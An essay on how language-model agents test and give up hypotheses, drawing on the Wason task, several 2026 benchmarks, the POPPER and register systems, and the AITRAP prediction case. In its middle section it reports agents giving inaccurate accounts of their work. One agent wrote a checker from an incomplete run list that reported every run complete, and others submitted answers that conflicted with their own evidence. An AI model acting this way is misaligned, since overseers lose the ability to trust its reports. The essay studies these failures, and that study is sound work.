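In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple obeyed a hidden rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Participants tried to discover it by proposing other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes both times. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so more tests of this kind would never reveal the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because that triple doesn't fit the guess but the experimenter would still say yes.

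Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 found it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Psychologists call the habit of testing only cases that fit one's guess confirmation bias, but such tests are sometimes the right ones. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it depends on how the guess relates to the truth:

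| True rule | Guess | A test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 3 breaks the guess, but the answer is yes |
| Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but the answer is no |
| Even numbers | Increasing numbers | 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but the answer is no; 6, 4, 2 breaks it, but the answer is yes |

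A participant doesn't know which row applies, so they should try both kinds of test. The shop owner's first figures all came from countries with the new checkout page, which is like proposing only triples that fit the guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a set of 100 word games for language models. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and has to find the category they belong to. The answer is "animal", but all three are vertebrates, so a model's first guess is likely to be too narrow. The model has up to 20 turns. For each test, it states its current hypothesis and proposes three new items. If it guesses "vertebrates", proposing birds and frogs will never show that the guess is too narrow, but proposing three insects will.

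Of the twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75 percent of the games. Only 27 percent of its tests were confirming, meaning that it expected the result to fit its hypothesis. The models that did not reason before answering won at most 41 percent of their games, and between 66 and 82 percent of their tests were confirming. Across all twelve, models that relied more on confirming tests tended to win fewer games (a correlation of −0.78).

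The researchers designed the games so that the first guess would be too narrow, which makes confirming tests useless. So the result doesn't show that models should always look for cases outside their hypothesis. Refuting a hypothesis also isn't enough to win. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own hypothesis in 59 percent of its tests, more often than GPT-5.2-Chat (50 percent), but won fewer games. In 92 percent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point tried a hypothesis about the words themselves, such as that they all begin with the same letter.

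Prompts can change how models test their hypotheses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven model setups a version of the number task with many different rules. One prompt had the model take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Another had it find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. In the six setups that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the share of rules found from 42 to 56 percent on average. In the five that did not reason, the two-rule prompt lowered it from 19 to 13 percent, perhaps because the models had more to keep track of.

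### Finding counterexamples

Refuting someone else's claim can be harder than choosing a good triple. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 subtly wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The model has to produce a valid input that makes the program give the wrong output. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, managed this for about 9 percent of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Showing the model a correct program as well hardly helped. The researchers removed programs that random inputs could break and favored those that had passed many of the contest's own tests, so 9 percent is not a typical rate for finding bugs.

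That result is now mostly of historical interest. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that a model trained on formal counterexample problems was much better than existing models at finding counterexamples. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that such training also helped on problems unlike those in the training set. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable mathematical conjectures that AI disproved in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Current models can find refutations when asked to and when a computer can check the answer. But an agent working on its own project has to think of looking for a refutation itself, and it usually has no computer check for the answer.

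### Acting on what they find

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs of three models on tasks in eight areas of science. The 26 percent figure that Bisht and colleagues cite comes from this evaluation. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the metals dissolved in a sample or the layout of a hidden circuit.

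Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labeled the steps in a sample of the runs. It marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and recorded how the steps connected. In 68 percent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent, it made a claim without designing a test for it. It revised a belief because of a refutation in 26 percent, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7 percent.

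In one run, an agent working out the structure of an unknown molecule proposed a structure whose hydrogen NMR spectrum should show a signal from six hydrogen atoms at 1.46 ppm. The measured spectrum had a signal from three hydrogen atoms at 1.43 ppm. The agent noted the discrepancy but still submitted the structure as its final answer, much like the models that label a fact as weakening their conclusion and then keep the conclusion.

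The 26 percent is a share of all the runs in the sample, including any in which nothing refuted the agent's beliefs, so it is not the chance that an agent changes its mind after a refutation. Agents ignored results most often (82 percent) in the procedural tasks, where an unused result may do little harm, but the rate was still high (60 percent) in the tasks that required hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind today's best.

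Newer agents have similar problems on harder work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers, and nine agents each attempted 15 of these. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. The researchers read the records of 64 attempts and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58. This includes both accepting a result despite contradictory evidence and treating a limited check as if it covered everything, so not all 58 cases are ignored refutations.

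In one of their examples, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

Another example seems less blameworthy. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed its target and did worse than the old one on three further materials, and reported this in a paper. Lee and colleagues count this as insufficient backtracking because the agent stopped looking for a better method, but reporting the failure was the right response to contrary evidence.

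Agents can also accept refutation too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors', rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as findings. When the agents received criticism of the design in reviews, they mostly added caveats.

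Such a rejection is hasty. Suppose an experiment reports an effect 5 percent of the time when there is none, and only 20 percent of the time when the hypothesized effect is real. Finding nothing then has a probability of 0.80 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false, so someone who was 50 percent confident in the hypothesis should drop only to 46 percent. If the experiment were large enough to detect a real effect 90 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower that confidence from 50 percent to about 10 percent. An agent's promise to give up its hypothesis "if the experiment shows no effect" therefore means little unless the agent also states how large the experiment will be.

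### Tests with a fixed error rate

Ríos-García and colleagues ran the model in two software frameworks and found that the choice of framework made little difference. But neither framework had any rules about hypotheses, such as what should happen when a test fails. Other researchers have built such rules into the software.

One such system bears the philosopher's name in capitals. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how POPPER tests a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal:

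1. The user sets the share of false hypotheses that the system may wrongly accept, for example 10 percent.
2. A design agent proposes a test. It sees what the columns in the available databases are called, but not the data, so it can't choose a test whose result it already knows.
3. Another model call judges whether the test is relevant, and the system discards it if not.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis, here that there is no connection, is true.
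5. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. If the product reaches 1/0.10, or 10, the system declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it tests again until it reaches a set limit.

The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

E-values let the agent stop testing at any point. If an agent instead ran up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis and accepted the hypothesis as soon as one p-value fell below 0.10, it would do so 41 percent of the time. An e-value works like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each dollar bet returns at most a dollar on average, so a gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings has at most a 10 percent chance of ever turning one dollar into ten.

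For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which with κ at 0.5 is an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, an e-value of 5.33, which brought the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but judging by the later total, it was counted as another 0.5. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, an e-value of about 23, which raised the product to 30.78, above 10.

Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER accepted true hypotheses and false ones, which they created by shuffling the data. They compared it with a general coding agent and with altered versions of POPPER. They used two test sets, one covering six fields and the other about genes and interleukin-2.

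| Method | False accepted, mixed set | True accepted, mixed set | False accepted, gene set | True accepted, gene set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with a model judging the strength of evidence | 15.2% | 42.8% | 1.6% | 18.5% |
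| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |

POPPER improved the results as well as the record of them, accepting many more true hypotheses than the coding agent while keeping false acceptances near the chosen rate of 10 percent. The guarantee depends on the model, however. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false hypotheses in the gene set.

Its tests are also open to Duhem's objection. Rejecting the null hypothesis that two quantities are unrelated supports the main hypothesis only if the quantities would be unrelated when the main hypothesis is false. The relevance check is supposed to ensure this, but in a sample of tests it approved 85 percent, while human raters approved 77 percent.

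POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis and, despite its name, never refutes the user's hypothesis. If it fails to refute the null, it reports only that the user's claim is not validated. Based on the gene set's figures, a person's confidence in a claim should rise from 80 percent to about 97 percent if POPPER validates it, and fall only to about 65 percent if it doesn't. To find out whether the redesign claim is wrong, an owner would have to make "the redesign caused more than half of the fall" the null hypothesis.

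### A register of beliefs

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol allows an agent to refute its own hypothesis. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent a register in which it must enter each hypothesis, an observation it predicts and a starting probability. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software lets a hypothesis be marked as supported only when its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only when it is at most 0.2. Every entry stays in the register permanently.

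In one task, the agent studied how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals, according to a fixed simulation model. The register shows that it proposed an explanation based on the atoms' electrons and gave it a probability of 0.50, which evidence lowered to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. After both refutations, it turned to a different kind of electronic effect, which became part of its final rule.

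Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the agent that had the register with one that planned its work but had no register. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The setup partly explains this difference, because only the agent with the register had a tool for stating beliefs. They did not compare how accurate the two agents' conclusions were. The agent with the register checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but there was no similar check of the planning agent. The comparison therefore shows that the agent with the register kept a better record, but it doesn't establish whether its science was better.

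The thresholds are also less strict than they look, because the agent chooses the probabilities. After a bad result, it can keep a hypothesis by lowering its probability to 0.25, where the software does not require a refutation. The rule prevents the agent from giving a verdict that contradicts its stated probability, but it can't ensure that the agent updates that probability properly on the evidence.

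Takahara and Mizoguchi also noticed that every hypothesis the agent initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. They suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

The high starting values may have an innocent explanation, since most belonged to hypotheses that the agent had made by refining or merging earlier ones, which already had evidence behind them. But merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported", so many of them could count as supported without rising any further. And if the probabilities were accurate, a few of these hypotheses should have failed. Ten independent hypotheses that each have an 80 percent chance of being true have only an 11 percent chance of all being true.

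The record alone can't settle this, because weak and strong tests of a true hypothesis leave similar entries. It would help to assess each test's severity, as Mayo does, by asking how probable a worse result would have been if the hypothesis were false. Researchers could also plant plausible false hypotheses in the register at 0.8 and see how many the agent refutes.

### More tests, few more discoveries

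*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making agents look for refutation helps them discover more. The agents explore an invented world of machines, plants and shipments. They first learn a theory that each visible object works independently. The theory fits the first cases exactly but then starts to fail, because several visible objects are really one hidden individual that acts through them in turn. An agent has 200 actions to work this out.

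In one version, extra software keeps a list of rival explanations and the outcomes they predict, and screens the agent's next test based on which explanations it could refute. The agent still chooses what to do. In 18 of 39 attempts without this software, the agent never intervened in the world. With the software, this happened in 5 attempts. Agents with the software made on average only 0.26 more of the 18 possible discoveries, and the uncertainty interval includes zero. Having the agent periodically rewrite a summary of its best explanation worked about as well and needed roughly a twentieth as many extra model calls.

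The agents' main difficulty was coming up with the concepts a better theory needed. When they had to find these themselves, the eleven models in the basic setup gave up the taught theory in an average of 46 percent of attempts, but never came up with the hidden individuals that explain its failures. In Wason's task, someone who learns that "even numbers going up by two" is wrong can easily think of "increasing numbers". Here the better theory needs an idea that the agent has never met in this world. A refutation condition is useful for dropping a bad explanation but may be of little help in finding a new one.

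### A prediction that its author refuted

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes an agent whose registered prediction failed in October 2026 and who applied the agreed criterion as written. The agent was working on AITRAP, a platform where agents extend one another's work on six problems and keep a permanent public record. A contribution that continues work from a different problem is called a bridge. On 19 October the agent registered the prediction that most bridges would continue to be attached to one particular line of work. By the next day, five of the nine recorded bridges were attached to that line.

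Nobody could have tested the claim in that form, because it did not define a bridge, say what belonged to the line of work, or name the data that would decide. Other participants challenged it, and the author revised the criterion three times:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original claim |
| 2 | A definition of what belongs to the line of work |
| 3 | Judgment at the first snapshot with at least 20 bridges; automatic refutation if none arrives by 25 November |
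| 4 | All the rules in one text, with a threshold of 50 percent and a check that the counting program reproduces the nine known cases |

The author posted version 4 on 21 October. The deciding snapshot, from 25 October, contained 79 bridges, of which 9 (11.4 percent) belonged to the line of work. Of the 70 bridges added to the original nine, only 4 belonged to it. The author declared the claim refuted and gave up the stake attached to it.

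Checking the counting program against nine known cases exposed an error. The program was comparing shortened identifiers with full ones, so it found no matches and reported 0 of 79. The author corrected it before judging the claim. The error would not have changed the verdict, but the published number would have been wrong.

This is a single case, and the people reporting it are not independent. One of them founded the platform and is the person behind the agent whose claim failed. He lost a stake in the platform's economy but gained an example that makes the platform look honest. Lei and Lei also describe the counting program as their own, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was the agent's. The case shows that a rule like this can work in public, but it is weak evidence that a language model would follow one if left alone.

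### When a revision is a rescue

Most of the three revisions made it easier to refute the claim, though making them within three days may look like moving the goalposts. Five of nine bridges supported the claim, and waiting for 20 put that lead at risk. The deadline added another way for the claim to fail. Nobody could judge the original wording, but with the new definitions, a count could refute it.

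Whether a qualification is legitimate depends partly on when it is added. Shortly before version 4 appeared, AITRAP changed the rewards it pays agents, and the number of bridges then grew quickly. Lei and Lei suspect that this is why the claim failed so badly, but they present it as a hypothesis and do not change the verdict. Adding the words "as long as the reward rules stay the same" on 20 October would have clarified the claim, but by 25 October the result was already known, and the same words would have been an ad hoc rescue that turned a refutation into an exception. The author could still have registered the narrower claim as a new one and tested it on later data.

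The revisions do not fully meet Popper's demand to fix the criterion beforehand, because the author had seen some of the data while making them. Lei and Lei accurately describe the criterion as "converged under challenge and then locked". The count was 11.4 percent against a threshold of 50, so probably no reasonable choice among the definitions would have changed the outcome. If the count had been 48 percent, the early look at the data would have mattered much more.

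Revising a claim after it has been refuted is also sometimes fair. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) had models work on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, and some of their counterexamples worked only because the published statement had left out a condition. In one case, a reviewing model judged that the counterexample exploited a missing assumption rather than refuting the intended conjecture. The published statement is still false, and its author should say so. But adding the assumption is a fair correction if the author's earlier work already relied on it. An author who adds another assumption after every counterexample, without such evidence that it was intended, is shielding the conjecture from refutation.

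The shop owner can hold a chatbot to the same standard. If the chatbot is told that orders fell by 9 percent and replies that its claim was about orders from returning customers, the owner should check whether an earlier message made that distinction. If none did, the condition for refuting the original claim has been met, and the claim about returning customers is a new one that needs its own test.

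### Conditions that models honor and conditions that software enforces

A model honors a condition if it withdraws the claim when the condition is met, with nothing forcing it to. A procedure enforces a condition if the claim falls whatever the model would have done. The systems described here enforce different things:

| System | Fixed from outside | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | The error rate, the formula for combining results, and no access to the data when choosing a test | Which tests to run, and the code that runs them |
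| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | The thresholds for a verdict, and the permanent record | The probabilities, and whether the evidence is sound |
| Falsification software in UltraDiscovery | A list of rival explanations, and a screening of tests | Every action, and whether to change its explanation |
| AITRAP | The public record of the claim and its criterion | Declaring the claim refuted |

AITRAP comes closest to giving an example of a refutation condition that its author honored, although the author had an audience. The platform did not carry out the refutation, and its software had no way to mark a claim as refuted, so the author had to post the result as an ordinary contribution.

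One version of POPPER uses a model instead of a fixed formula to judge the evidence. With the model, false acceptances rose from 10.3 to 15.2 percent on the mixed set and from 8.5 to 18.0 percent on another gene set. They fell from 8.2 to 1.6 percent on the interleukin-2 set, but the model also missed most of the true hypotheses there. Because the model was too lenient on two sets and too strict on the third, requiring stronger evidence would not be enough to correct its errors.

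When a rule forces an agent to drop a claim once the agent's stated condition for retracting it is met, observers can't tell whether the agent would have dropped the claim without the rule. To find out, researchers would have to run the agent many times with and without the rule and compare how often it drops the claim when the condition is met, which none of these studies did.

This hardly matters for a decision that has to be right, such as whether to keep an expensive new checkout page. Enforcement is often the better choice because it does not depend on the model's self-knowledge. But it is only as reliable as the parts the agent doesn't control. Claude Fable 5's checker approved an incomplete set of experiments because the agent had built the checker. A rule can also enforce a bad condition, or a good one in the wrong circumstances. Software that restores the old page whenever orders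 in the other four countries fall by 6 percent would do so even if a courier strike had caused the fall.

The model could therefore propose the condition, while the owner takes the order counts directly from the shop's records and someone other than the model checks the assumptions behind the condition. If the condition is met and the assumptions hold, the owner drops the redesign claim, whatever the model replies.
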